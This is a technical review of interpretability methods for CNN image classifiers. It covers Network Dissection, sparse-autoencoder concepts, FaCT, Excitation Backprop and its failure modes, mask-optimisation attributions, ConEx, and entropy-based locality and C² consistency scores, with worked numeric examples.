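Five early features may fail to predict a class even though each makes sense on its own. For example, a detector for yellow patches is easy to understand but does little to identify which of 200 bird species is in the picture.

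In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted how many units in AlexNet's five convolutional layers people could interpret. People wrote a short description of the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. A unit counted as interpretable if other people judged its description valid. The table leaves out a few units that responded to materials.

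| Layer | Interpretable units | Colours and textures | Parts, objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 98 | 26 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 108 | 137 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 91 | 158 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 35 | 151 |

The share of interpretable units rises only from 59% in the first layer to 76% in the last, but nearly all of those in the first layer respond to colours and textures, while most of those in the last respond to parts, objects and scenes. People also found early units somewhat harder to describe. Raters accepted human descriptions 82% of the time for conv1 and 91% for conv5.

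Zhou and colleagues also developed Network Dissection, an automatic way to label units. It takes the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and measures their overlap with regions people have labelled, such as "sky" or "striped". Raters accepted the automatic labels only 37% of the time for conv1, compared with 71% for conv5. Automatic counts may therefore understate how readable early layers are, especially since a unit scores poorly if the list of labels has no word for its pattern.

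Another of their experiments shows that a layer can become much harder to read with almost no loss of predictive power. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them while preserving the information. The number of distinct concepts that matched single units fell by 80%. But when they retrained the later layers on the rotated activations, the network's accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without the rotation.

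Some units in early layers respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes them hard to describe. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to separate these patterns in five early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. The autoencoders produced two to eight times as many features as each layer had units. One unit that earlier researchers could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and fine stripes.

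The clearest results concern curves. Earlier work had found units that each respond to curves in a particular orientation, but some orientations had no unit. Gorton tested the new features on artificial curves and found some that responded to the missing orientations. Another unit, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on active features, the mixed feature weakened and the two separate ones grew stronger, which suggests that the mixture was partly a flaw of the autoencoder.

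Gorton presents these as examples rather than a systematic count, so they don't show what share of early features is readable. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), says that understanding the network at a larger scale needs more work.

Sparse autoencoders also get more training examples than explanation networks. They only have to reconstruct activations, so every position in every image is a separate example. On the bird images, pool1 would provide 8,050 × 12,544, or about 101 million, examples. An explanation network also has to predict the logit, and each image has only one. There may be plenty of data to find readable early features, but far too little to learn how those features combine to identify a goldfinch.

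### FaCT: adding up concepts from any layer

*FaCT* builds a classifier whose own calculation splits exactly into contributions from concepts, so it doesn't need a second network to learn that combination by imitating the classifier. This works at any layer and relies on B-cos layers and sparse autoencoders.

Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit adds no constant to its weighted sum and doesn't replace negative sums with zero. Its weights ŵ form a vector of length 1, and for an input x it computes

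output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B − 1)

The cosine is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 when they are at right angles. With B greater than 1, a poor match reduces the output, so training tends to align the weights with patterns in the input.

For a given image, the cosine is a fixed number that can be multiplied into the weights, so the unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose B is 2, the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the input is (3, 4). The cosine is 1, and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The first component contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2, which together account for the whole output.

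A chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so multiplying together the weights of all the layers after a given layer produces one set of weights that turns that layer's activations into the logit. These weights are exact, but they apply only to the image they were computed for.

The sparse autoencoder turns the activations into concepts. At each position in the chosen layer, it expresses them using a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and in the CNNs it keeps only the 8, 16 or 32 most active. It then rebuilds the activations from these concepts and passes them to the rest of the classifier, so the classifier can use only what the concepts contain. The autoencoder has no constants either, because a constant would add to the logit without belonging to any concept. The result is

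contribution of a concept = sum over positions of (weight for this image × concept's activation)

logit = sum of the contributions of all concepts

For a photograph of a school bus, for example, an early-layer concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. The same method can link concepts in different layers. An early concept for curves contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels.

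The SRAE predicts the logit separately, and its prediction can be wrong. In a FaCT network, the contributions always add up to the network's own logit, so the explanation stays exact even if the autoencoder loses information and the network's answers get worse.

Removing a concept may not lower the logit by exactly its contribution, even when the contributions sum exactly to the logit. In the example with weights (0.6, 0.8), the second input contributed 3.2. Changing the input from (3, 4) to (3, 0) removes that contribution, but it also lowers the cosine between the input and the weights from 1 to 0.6. The output therefore falls from 5 to 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, a drop of 3.92 rather than 3.2.

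### How FaCT performs at different layers

*FaCT* reports tests on two CNNs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and on a vision transformer. The CNN tests covered the ends of the last three of four large blocks. Adding the autoencoders to the B-cos networks lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% and added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image to DenseNet-121's running time.

An earlier layer needs more active concepts per image to reach the same accuracy, which fits the explanation that early evidence is spread over many small patterns. Far fewer concepts account for 80% of the positive contributions to one logit, because the full set has to cover all 1,000 classes.

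Concepts from early layers included red dots, curves, tiles and green backgrounds, while those from later layers included baby faces, shorelines and ping-pong balls. In DenseNet-121, more of the concepts in the earlier blocks were shared by many classes. A ResNet-34 trained on the CUB bird dataset showed a similar pattern. Its second block had concepts for curves, yellow feathers and wing edges, along with more background concepts such as branches and water. Its third block had more bird parts, such as heads, beaks and legs, many of which were shared between species. Accuracy on CUB fell by less than 1% at the third and fourth blocks.

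In deletion tests, deleting concepts in the order of their FaCT contributions lowered the logit and accuracy faster than using either of two other importance measures, and the difference was largest at early layers. This was partly because of a small group of concepts in the second block that were active in every image. They may represent an average activation that the autoencoder needs to reconstruct any image. Deleting a few of them made accuracy collapse. FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers deleted only the other concepts.

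These always-active concepts are a problem for readers because they can be essential to the calculation and rank near the top of an explanation, but cannot help distinguish a school bus from a goldfinch.

FaCT also lacks two properties that Qi and colleagues wanted in an explanation network. It doesn't explain an existing classifier such as their VGG19, because it needs a network built from B-cos layers, and its explanations draw on thousands of concepts instead of five. *FaCT* acknowledges that an exact account of the calculation doesn't guarantee that people can understand every concept, and leaves open whether a network without the uninterpretable concepts could perform as well.

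The CNN tests also did not cover any layer comparable to VGG19's pool1 or pool2, where the convolutional explanation network had its largest errors. The end of ResNet-50's second block, for example, has a 28-by-28 grid, the same size as VGG19's pool3.

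## Showing where in the image each concept lies

A concept feature is a single number, so an explanation network can't by itself show whether the feature responds to a goldfinch's forehead or to the branch under its feet. A second method has to trace the number back to the pixels. Qi and colleagues used Excitation Backprop, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced for locating objects in photographs. They preferred it to two other heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and RISE, because its maps were more detailed and less blurry. They calculated the locality and orthogonality scores from these maps, so errors in the maps carry over to the scores.

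### Passing credit down through positive weights

Excitation Backprop starts at one unit and divides credit among the units below it, layer by layer:

1. Give the starting unit, here a concept feature, a credit of 1.
2. Divide the credit among the units that feed into it, in proportion to activation × weight. Units with negative weights get nothing.
3. Repeat this for every unit in the next layer down, adding up the credit that each lower unit receives. A max-pooling unit passes all its credit to the one activation it kept.
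4. Stop at a convolutional layer, add up the credit of all the filters at each position, and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Zhang and colleagues interpret a unit's credit as the probability that a random walk down from the starting unit passes through it. For VGG16, they stopped at the fourth pooling layer, where each position covers a square 16 pixels wide.

Suppose a concept feature is computed from two units, A and B, and both take input from two places in the image, a forehead with activation 4 and a branch with activation 2. Unit A weights the forehead by 1 and the branch by 0.5, so its activation is 4 + 1 = 5, and 4/5 of its credit goes to the forehead and 1/5 to the branch. Unit B weights the forehead by 0.25 and the branch by 2, so its activation is 1 + 4 = 5, and 1/5 of its credit goes to the forehead and 4/5 to the branch.

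If the concept feature has weights of 3 for A and 1 for B, the two units contribute 15 and 5, so A gets 0.75 of the credit and B gets 0.25. The forehead then gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and the branch gets 0.35.

### Subtracting the opposite feature

Ignoring negative weights can give credit to a place that lowers the feature. Suppose the weight for B is −1 instead of 1. The feature is then 3 × 5 − 5 = 10. The forehead adds 3 × 4 − 1 = 11, and the branch adds 3 × 1 − 4 = −1. But because B's negative weight is ignored, all the credit goes to A, and a fifth of it still goes to the branch.

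The contrastive version corrects for this with an imaginary opposite feature, whose weights have the reverse signs. Its credit all goes to B. Subtracting its map from the original one and setting negative values to zero gives the contrastive map:

| Map | Forehead | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Opposite feature | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Difference | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Contrastive map | 0.6 | 0 |

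In practice, Zhang and colleagues subtract the credits one layer below the starting unit and send the difference down in a single pass. This gives the same result because each later step only multiplies and adds credits. In one of their photographs, the plain map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra, while the contrastive map concentrated on the elephant.

Qi and colleagues repeat the contrastive calculation starting from each of the five concept features, passing credit back through the SRAE's encoder and then through the explained network. They scale each map separately for each image, so its brightness shows where a feature's credit lies but not how much the feature contributes to the logit. A feature that contributes 63.1 can have as bright a map as one that contributes 1, so each map needs the feature's contribution printed above it.

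### Finding the object is not enough

Zhang and colleagues tested their maps with the Pointing Game, which checks whether a map's brightest point falls on the right kind of object. On COCO photographs, which often contain several kinds of object, the contrastive maps for VGG16 succeeded 49.6% of the time. The non-contrastive version scored 39.5%, a gradient-based method 37.1%, and always pointing at the centre of the image 27.7%.

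This is good evidence that the contrastive maps can find objects, but a classifier doesn't always rely on the object it names. In one photograph, the map for "sink" highlighted the tap, probably because sinks and taps usually appear together. The Pointing Game counts this as a miss, although the map may correctly show what the classifier used.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs. The contrastive version had an error rate of 57.0%, compared with 38.7% for the plain version, because it usually highlighted only the object's most distinctive part. A concept feature's map may therefore be compact partly because of the contrastive subtraction, rather than because the concept itself is compact.

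Li later wrote that Excitation Backprop was "not always reliable", despite its high Pointing Game scores. Li cited later research showing that maps of this kind tend to follow strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them. Such maps can still locate objects, because objects usually have strong edges. The group concluded that explaining a whole class first requires reliable maps of single images.

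### Maps that barely depend on later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested many methods that replace the ordinary gradient with their own rules for passing credit back through the network. Every method except DeepLIFT produced maps that were nearly independent of the network's later layers. The methods tested included Excitation Backprop and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that uses the same positive-only rule.

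Repeated mixing causes this. Suppose each of a network's many layers splits credit as in the example, with 0.8 going to one place and 0.2 to the other. If all the credit starts with A, the first place has 0.8 of it after one layer, 0.539 after five and 0.503 after ten. If it all starts with B, the first place has 0.497 after ten layers. The two maps are almost the same, although they started from different units.

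Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change the map's overall strength but not its pattern, and scaling the map removes any difference in strength.

They checked this on 200 ImageNet photographs using VGG16 and ResNet-50. For the affected methods, a map explaining the correct class was almost identical to one explaining a randomly chosen class. For example, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph hardly differed. The maps also barely changed when they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and continuing into the convolutional layers.

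DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative credit affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps also stopped depending on the later layers, as their theory predicted. This is strong evidence that the positive-only rule causes the problem.

The contrastive version reintroduces negative credit, but only at the first step. Sixt and colleagues accept that this makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but argue that the mixing continues below that step and that more fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive again. They infer this from the form of the rule rather than from a separate measurement. In the example, ten layers shrink a difference of 1 and −1 to about 0.006 and −0.006. Scaling restores the brightness of this difference, so the contrastive map still distinguishes A from B, but it shows only a tiny remainder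 of the original credit. In a larger network, that remainder can also become a fixed pattern.

This is a particular concern for the SRAE. When the contrastive method explains a VGG logit, the credit passes through two more fully connected layers between the subtraction and the last pooling layer. For a concept feature, it passes through three, because two of the encoder's layers lie in between. The SRAE's maps still show some difference between features, since the goldfinch's two main maps fall on different parts, but they may be less precise than they look.

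*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably, arguing that they represent the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. It also notes that they have helped to detect spurious correlations. Even under this interpretation, a map of the information that reaches a layer does not necessarily separate the concept features computed from it.

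### How bad maps would corrupt the scores

The SRAE's encoder comes after the explained network's convolutional layers, so a map that doesn't depend on later layers doesn't reflect what distinguishes one concept feature from another. Suppose one feature responds only to the forehead and another only to the wing, but both maps show the bird's whole outline. The locality score, an entropy over the bird's parts, would wrongly indicate that each feature is spread out. The orthogonality scores, which use correlations between maps, would wrongly indicate that the two features are duplicates.

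Errors can also make a poor explanation look good. If a feature depends on the whole bird but its map follows only the sharp edge of the beak, the feature will get a good locality score.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that better heat-map methods have since appeared, but note that they used the same method for the concept features and for the single map of the logit. This makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't guarantee equal errors, because the two kinds of map are computed through different numbers of layers. A useful check would be to randomise only the encoder's weights and redraw the maps. If the locality and orthogonality scores barely changed, they would not be evidence about the learned concepts.

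### The masking test and its revision

Qi and colleagues tested whether their maps covered the evidence the classifier needs. They kept only the highlighted pixels, painted the rest black, and used an inpainting algorithm to fill the black areas from their surroundings. Then they ran the classifier on the inpainted images. The test covered 30 randomly chosen bird species, for which the classifier was 87.98% accurate on the original images.

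In the preprint, Qi and colleagues kept every pixel with at least 5% of a map's highest value. Accuracy was 84.28% with the concept maps and 67.42% with a single map of the logit. The threshold didn't fix the number of pixels, and five maps can easily keep more of the image than one, so the difference in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a single map misses much of the evidence.

For the journal version, they kept the same number of pixels for both:

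| Pixels kept | Accuracy, concept maps | Accuracy, single map |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 67.67% | 67.13% |
| 500 | 74.56% | 73.81% |
| 1,000 | 82.97% | 82.64% |

The advantage shrank from almost 17 percentage points to less than one. At 1,000 pixels, the gap is 0.33 points, or about six photographs even if the test used every photograph of the 30 species. The preprint's single map did about as well as one that keeps 300 pixels, while its concept maps did better than ones that keep 1,000, which may explain why the preprint overstated the advantage.

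The revised result still shows that splitting the evidence into five maps doesn't lose any of it. But the test can't show whether each map belongs to the right concept, because swapping two features' maps would leave the same pixels visible. It also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen pixels. A thousand pixels are only 2% of a 224-by-224 image, but if they are scattered over the bird, inpainting may restore much of its colouring even if they are poorly chosen.

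### Finding the pixels by changing them

A more direct way to find the pixels that matter is to change them and run the network again. Pixel deletion and insertion work like the concept tests used for FACE, but they remove pixels from the image, or restore them to a blurred or blank one, in order of their importance on the map, and record the class probability. Each test's score is the area under its probability curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

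Mask optimisation searches for a map that does well on such a test. Each pixel gets a number from 0 to 1 for how far to blend it into a blurred copy of the image, and the search minimises

class score of the blended image + size of the mask + roughness of the mask

The last two terms favour small, smooth regions. Unlike Excitation Backprop, this method runs the whole network forward on every changed image, so its result depends on the later layers.

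However, the search can get stuck. If blurring a few pixels of a bird's head hardly changes the score, the gradient does little to show where to blur next, even though blurring the whole head would change the classification. I-GOS, which Li's group introduced in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), also calculates gradients on images partway between the original and the blurred copy. The score falls steeply at some of those images, so the combined gradient is a better guide.

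I-GOS sometimes found adversarial masks, which disrupt the classifier by changing a few pixels without covering the features it relies on. Such a mask has an excellent deletion score, but the classifier cannot classify the image confidently from those pixels alone. The group's next method, iGOS++, therefore optimises insertion as well. Li reports that this raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% for 7-by-7 masks, and from 59% to 72% for 28-by-28 and 224-by-224 masks.

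Those gains come partly from optimising for the test itself. A medical example is more convincing. iGOS++ showed that a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19 sometimes focused on a printed character in the corner of the image. Grad-CAM's coarser map pointed only to the chest. The network still detected COVID-19 when it was shown the character with only a blurred chest. Removing such characters from the data made the classifiers work better on new images.

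The main objection to deletion tests, that changed inputs may be unlike anything the network has seen, also applies to these methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, lists implausible explanations as a common result of unrealistic changes. Li's group tried to limit this problem by blurring parts of the image instead of blacking them out, adding random noise during the search, and discouraging the mask from changing within areas of similar colour. Li also considers insertion much more important than deletion, because adversarial masks score badly on insertion.

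The search could map a concept feature by minimising that feature instead of the class score. This would need a separate search for every feature in every image, but it would directly test whether blurring the forehead lowers the "red forehead" feature.

### Maps that add up exactly

In a network built from B-cos layers, no search or special credit rule is necessary. *B-cos Networks* (2022) shows that each unit, in any layer, is a weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights that depend on the image. *FaCT* extends this to the concepts of its sparse autoencoder:

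concept activation = sum over pixels of (weight for this image × pixel value)

This works because the autoencoder's encoder has no constants, and setting a negative value to zero is the same as multiplying it by zero. In the example with the forehead and the branch, such a map would show contributions of 11 and −1, which add up to the feature's value of 10. The calculation includes the encoder's weights, so the map reflects them. But such maps can't be made for VGG networks, which lack B-cos layers.

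### ConEx: combining a concept's location with its relevance

A strong map of a concept can still be misleading if the concept doesn't affect the decision. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, address this by multiplying two maps of an ordinary CNN:

concept importance = presence of the concept × relevance to the class

If a forehead has a presence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.5, its importance is 0.45. A red berry with the same presence but no relevance gets 0.

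To build the presence map, ConEx first uses a language model to generate candidate visual attributes for each class and a segmentation model to outline them in photographs. It keeps the attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. For each one, it subtracts the average activations of other concepts' segments from the average activations of the concept's own segments. The difference gives each filter a weight, and the weighted sum of the filters' activations shows where the concept is present.

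ConEx computes its relevance map with a version of LRP that keeps negative relevance, rather than the positive-only version. Its rule closely resembles one that Sixt and colleagues found to remain sensitive to later layers.

ConEx then combines its concept maps, weighting each by the relative fall in the class probability when the concept's region is blanked out. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. On CUB bird images with a ResNet-50, the combined map had an insertion score of 59.5 and a deletion score of 8.2. The best competing method scored 58.1 and 9.2, and Grad-CAM scored 55.7 and 12.6.

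Elisha and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove without leaving unnatural gaps in the image. ConEx scored 0.64 for highlighting only the important parts, compared with 0.61 for the next best method, and 0.92 for distinguishing between classes, compared with 0.88.

The presence map seems to account for much of the improvement. Multiplying it by Grad-CAM instead of LRP gave an insertion score of 58.7 on ImageNet, compared with 54.9 for Grad-CAM alone and 59.2 for the full method. With SHAP, another attribution method, the score rose from 47.5 to 57.0.

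ConEx can't simply replace Excitation Backprop in an SRAE. Its presence map needs a layer that keeps spatial positions, while the SRAE's concept features come from a fully connected layer. ConEx also relies on a language model's list of concepts, which could leave out a cue like the kitchen lamps.

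## Measuring the locality of concepts

Researchers can compare each concept feature's heat map with the labelled parts of the bird to see how many parts it covers. Qi and colleagues measure this with an entropy, which is low when most of the heat lies on a few parts and high when it spreads over many.

### From a heat map to an entropy

Their first attempt was simpler. They scaled each heat map so that its pixels added up to 1, then read off the value at each labelled part. This gave reasonable results for the beak but not for the wing, because the label is a single pixel in the middle of the wing and the concept features mostly respond to its edges. They therefore gave each part a region instead of a point:

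1. Divide the box around the bird into 15 regions by assigning every pixel to the nearest labelled part. This is called a Voronoi diagram.
2. Weight each pixel by 1 minus its distance from that part's point, where the distance runs from 0 at the point to 1 at the farthest pixel in the region.
3. Add up the weighted heat in each region. Heat outside the box goes into a 16th region, called context.
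4. Average each region's total over the images.
5. Scale the averages into shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1, and calculate their entropy:

locality score = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆)

Suppose 0.7 of a feature's heat falls on the forehead, 0.2 on the crown and 0.1 on the beak. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to a score of 0.80. Raising e to this power gives 2.2, so the feature is as spread out as one that covers 2.2 regions evenly. The best score is 0, for a feature confined to one region, and the worst is ln 16, or 2.77, for one that covers all 16 evenly.

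Segmenting the parts automatically would have added errors. The regions also capture heatmap activation just outside the bird. The distance weighting keeps large regions such as the wing from always outweighing small ones such as the beak, and it gives less weight to background in the corners of the box.

But the weighting brings back some of the problems with using single points. Suppose 90% of a feature's heat lies along the edge of the wing, where pixels have a weight of 0.1, and 10% lies close to the beak's point, where they have a weight of 0.9. Both regions then have a weighted total of 0.09, so the feature seems to depend equally on the wing and the beak and scores 0.69. Without the weighting, it would score 0.33.

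A feature can also get a perfect 0 by responding only to the background outside the box, because all its heat is then in the context region. This could easily happen, since many of the maps that annotators left unnamed in the naming study highlighted background. The 16 shares are therefore worth reporting alongside the entropy.

### Results for birds and rooms

For the rooms, Qi and colleagues had exact object outlines, so they added up the heat inside each object. The table shows the average scores and the equivalent number of evenly covered regions or object categories.

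| Method | Score, birds | Regions (of 16) | Score, rooms | Categories (of 173) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 1.97 | 7.2 | 2.72 | 15.2 |
| Single units of Z | 1.97 | 7.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Lasso | 2.11 | 8.2 | 2.73 | 15.3 |
| Classic autoencoder | 2.12 | 8.4 | 2.76 | 15.8 |
| Stacked autoencoder | 2.20 | 9.0 | 2.78 | 16.1 |
| Plain network | 2.44 | 11.4 | 2.78 | 16.0 |
| Single heat map of the logit | 2.57 | 13.0 | 2.76 | 15.8 |

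For the birds, a single heat map covers about 13 regions, and an SRAE feature covers about seven. Some reduction is expected, because a map of the whole logit has to include every part that affects the score, while a concept feature needs only some of them. But the plain network also has five features, and each still covers about 11 regions. All three autoencoders do better than the plain network, although none has a locality term in its loss. This supports the expectation in the preprint that reconstruction would help separate the parts. The SRAE's lead over the stacked autoencoder could come from the logarithm in its loss, the pull-away term or both.

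The SRAE's score is almost the same as the average for single units of Z, which Qi and colleagues obtained by drawing a separate heat map for each of the 4,096 units. They conclude that the SRAE's concepts are nearly as local as this layer allows, because many of the layer's units already respond to several parts.

The entropy formula partly supports this conclusion. Leaving negative weights aside, a feature's heat map is a weighted average of the maps of the units it uses, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. If one unit responds only to the crown and another only to the tail, each scores 0, but a feature that uses both equally scores 0.69. A feature built from typical units of Z will therefore usually score 1.97 or worse. To do better, the encoder would have to give more weight to units that are more local than average, or use negative weights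 to cancel unwanted parts of the map.

Both are possible, so 1.97 is not a strict limit. It is an average over all the units, including many that have little to do with the species being explained, and some units must be more local than others. The two scores may also match partly because blurred heat maps and crowded part labels raise both.

For the rooms, the scores range only from 2.72 to 2.78. The SRAE still scores lowest, but unlike with the birds, the single heat map scores better than the plain network and the stacked autoencoder. Qi and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary among the ten rooms, so these small differences may mean nothing. They attribute the higher scores to the large number of object labels. The 15 or so categories for things on a bed can explain the higher scores by themselves, since a feature that covered all of them evenly would score ln 15, or 2.71,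 almost exactly the SRAE's average.

### Averaging before taking the entropy

The procedure averages the shares over all the images before it calculates the entropy, so a feature that is perfectly local in every image can get the same score as one that is spread over several parts. Suppose a feature falls only on the beak in half the images and only on the tail in the other half. Its average shares are 0.5 and 0.5, so it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A feature that covers the beak and the tail equally in every image also scores ln 2.

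The score therefore mixes locality with consistency. If each image's shares add up to 1, it splits exactly into two terms:

score = average entropy of the single images + average divergence of each image's shares from the average shares

The first term measures how far the feature spreads within an image. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the feature moves between images. The feature that alternates between beak and tail has terms of 0 and 0.69, and the one that always covers both has 0.69 and 0. A feature that divides its heat 80 to 20 in half the images and 20 to 80 in the rest has 0.50 and 0.19. All three have the same total, so reporting the two terms separately would distinguish them.

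Consistency matters because a feature that moves from part to part is hard to name. The downy woodpecker's merged feature deserves a worse score for this reason. But some movement is unrelated to the concept. CUB labels left and right eyes, wings and legs as separate parts, so a feature that always responds to the eye will fall on the left eye in some photographs and the right eye in others, depending on which way the bird faces. If the two are equally common, this alone adds 0.69 to the score.

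The average can also give a photograph in which the feature barely responds as much weight as one in which it responds strongly, because each map is scaled separately.

### The reviewers' objections

According to Li, the paper's reviewers criticized the locality score more than the other two measures. Many thought seven parts out of 15 was too many for one concept. They also questioned whether image classification is local.

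In reply to the first objection, Li points out that six of the parts are crowded onto the bird's head, where a smooth heat map easily spreads from one part to another. A feature that covers the six head parts evenly and nothing else scores ln 6, or 1.79. If 10% of its heat spreads over the other ten regions, it scores 2.17, equivalent to almost nine regions, although a person would still say it marks the head. The SRAE's average of 1.97 is therefore compatible with features that each mark one recognisable area.

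The same entropy could equally result from features that cover seven parts scattered over the whole bird. It is also hard to confirm a name as specific as "red forehead", because a blurred map of the forehead scores almost the same as a map of the whole head.

Li also blames CUB's single-point labels. The group considered PASCAL-Parts, a dataset with outlined parts, but found its parts too coarse. In Places365, the labels may not be at the same level as the concept. For example, when an explanation highlights a bed, the labels in that region may be bed, blanket, comforter, cushion, pillow or sheet.

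Suppose 30% of a feature's heat falls on the bed, 20% each on the pillow, sheet and blanket, and 10% on a lamp. The feature scores 1.56, equivalent to 4.7 categories. If the labels treated the bed and bedding as one object, the shares would be 90% and 10%, and the score would fall to 0.33, equivalent to 1.4 categories. Li would like a dataset that outlines every part and arranges the labels in a hierarchy, so researchers could choose the right level for each explanation.

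Qi and colleagues recommend using the score only to compare methods, and not giving much weight to the number of parts itself. This is reasonable for the bird images, where every method faces the same labels and the differences are large. It helps less with the room images, where the labels seem to hide most of the differences.

### Can a classifier decide from a small area?

The reviewers' other objection concerns the locality assumption, that a CNN doesn't need the whole image. The main evidence for this assumption comes from searching for small sets of ImageNet patches that keep 90% of a network's confidence. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, ran this search on a VGG network, blurring or blacking out the rest of each photograph. They call such a set a minimal sufficient region if removing any one patch would bring the confidence below that threshold.

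A grid of 49 patches has about 560 trillion possible subsets, so they used a beam search, which follows only the most promising ones. The widest version starts with the 15 patches ranked highest by an ordinary heat map, each as a candidate region. It extends each candidate in 15 ways, each time adding one of the highest-ranked patches not already in it. It then runs the network on all 225 results, keeps the 15 that give the highest confidence, and repeats these steps until the candidates are sufficient.

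The search found a sufficient region of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the image, in about 80% of the photographs. Regions of that size chosen directly from Grad-CAM or I-GOS heat maps were sufficient for only about 50%. The paper says the analysis used the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, but Li later gives the number as 5,000.

In one picture of a goldfinch, three different regions were each sufficient for a confident classification. In the widest search, 16% of the photographs had two sufficient regions, 8% had three and 7% had four or five, so roughly 30% had more than one. That search counted regions as different even if they shared one patch. When regions could not share any patches, 18% of the photographs had more than one. The paper also reports an average of about five regions when one patch could be shared and two when none could, which is hard to reconcile with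 these percentages.

These results are good evidence that a small area is often enough for a classification, but weaker evidence that individual concepts are local. The patches in a region don't have to touch, so ten of them could cover the head, a wing tip and the tail. Even if a region is sufficient on its own, the network may rely on other parts when it has the whole image. Because the search keeps the best of hundreds of candidates, it may also select patches that happen to produce high confidence in an unnaturally blurred image.

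The entropy score can also be misleading when more than one region is sufficient for recognition. If a network can recognise a goldfinch from either its head or its wing, a feature that responds to whichever is visible may describe the network correctly. It would still score as spread out, because the entropy is computed after averaging over the images.

### Concepts of any size

*FaCT* argues against assuming that concepts are small or correspond to parts of objects. Its classifier has exact pixel maps for its concepts, so a concept's size can be measured directly as the number of pixels that make up the top 80% of its positive contributions. The sizes varied widely across layers and types of network. A late layer of DenseNet-121 had a small concept for bike helmets, while an early layer of a vision transformer had a large one for wooden texture. Other concepts included fur and shorelines,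 which have no natural boundary. An explanation network trained to keep its features small might split such concepts or miss them.

Scores based on part labels have a related problem, because they depend on which parts people have labelled. *FaCT* gives examples from PartImageNet, a dataset of outlined object parts. Its labels leave out the mast of a ship and are too coarse for the blaze on a dog's face, although the classifier had a consistent concept for each. A label-based score would wrongly count these concepts as inconsistent.

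*FaCT* therefore introduces the C²-score, which measures whether a concept marks similar things in different images without using any part labels. It relies on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, which describes each place in an image with a list of numbers. Similar things, such as two dogs' muzzles, tend to have similar lists. The score has three steps:

description of a concept in image I = sum over pixels of (heat map share × DINOv2 numbers)

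consistency = sum over pairs of different images I and J of (sᵢ × sⱼ × cosine of the two descriptions)

C²-score = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of a random concept

The heat map shares in each image sum to 1. The weights sᵢ and sⱼ are the concept's relative activations in the two images, and the weights sum to 1 over all images. Images in which the concept is most active therefore count the most, unlike in the entropy score.

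Suppose a concept is active in three images with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cosine is 0.9 between the first and second images, 0.8 between the first and third, and 0.7 between the second and third. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so the consistency is 2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.51. Even if all the cosines were 1, the consistency would be only 0.62, because the formula leaves out pairs of an image with itself. The omission barely affects a concept that is active in many images, but it lowers the score of a rare one.

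The random concept has a random heat map for every image. Its consistency is close to 0 across ImageNet but averages 0.40 within a single class, because images in the same class already resemble one another. Methods that find separate concepts for each class would have an unfair advantage if this baseline were not subtracted.

In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts had an average C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's own channels. In the third block of DenseNet-121, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11. *FaCT* also compares the score with 38 people's ratings of how interpretable the late-layer concepts were. The correlation was positive for every participant, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. The participants rated interpretability rather than consistency, so the correlation supports the score only indirectly.

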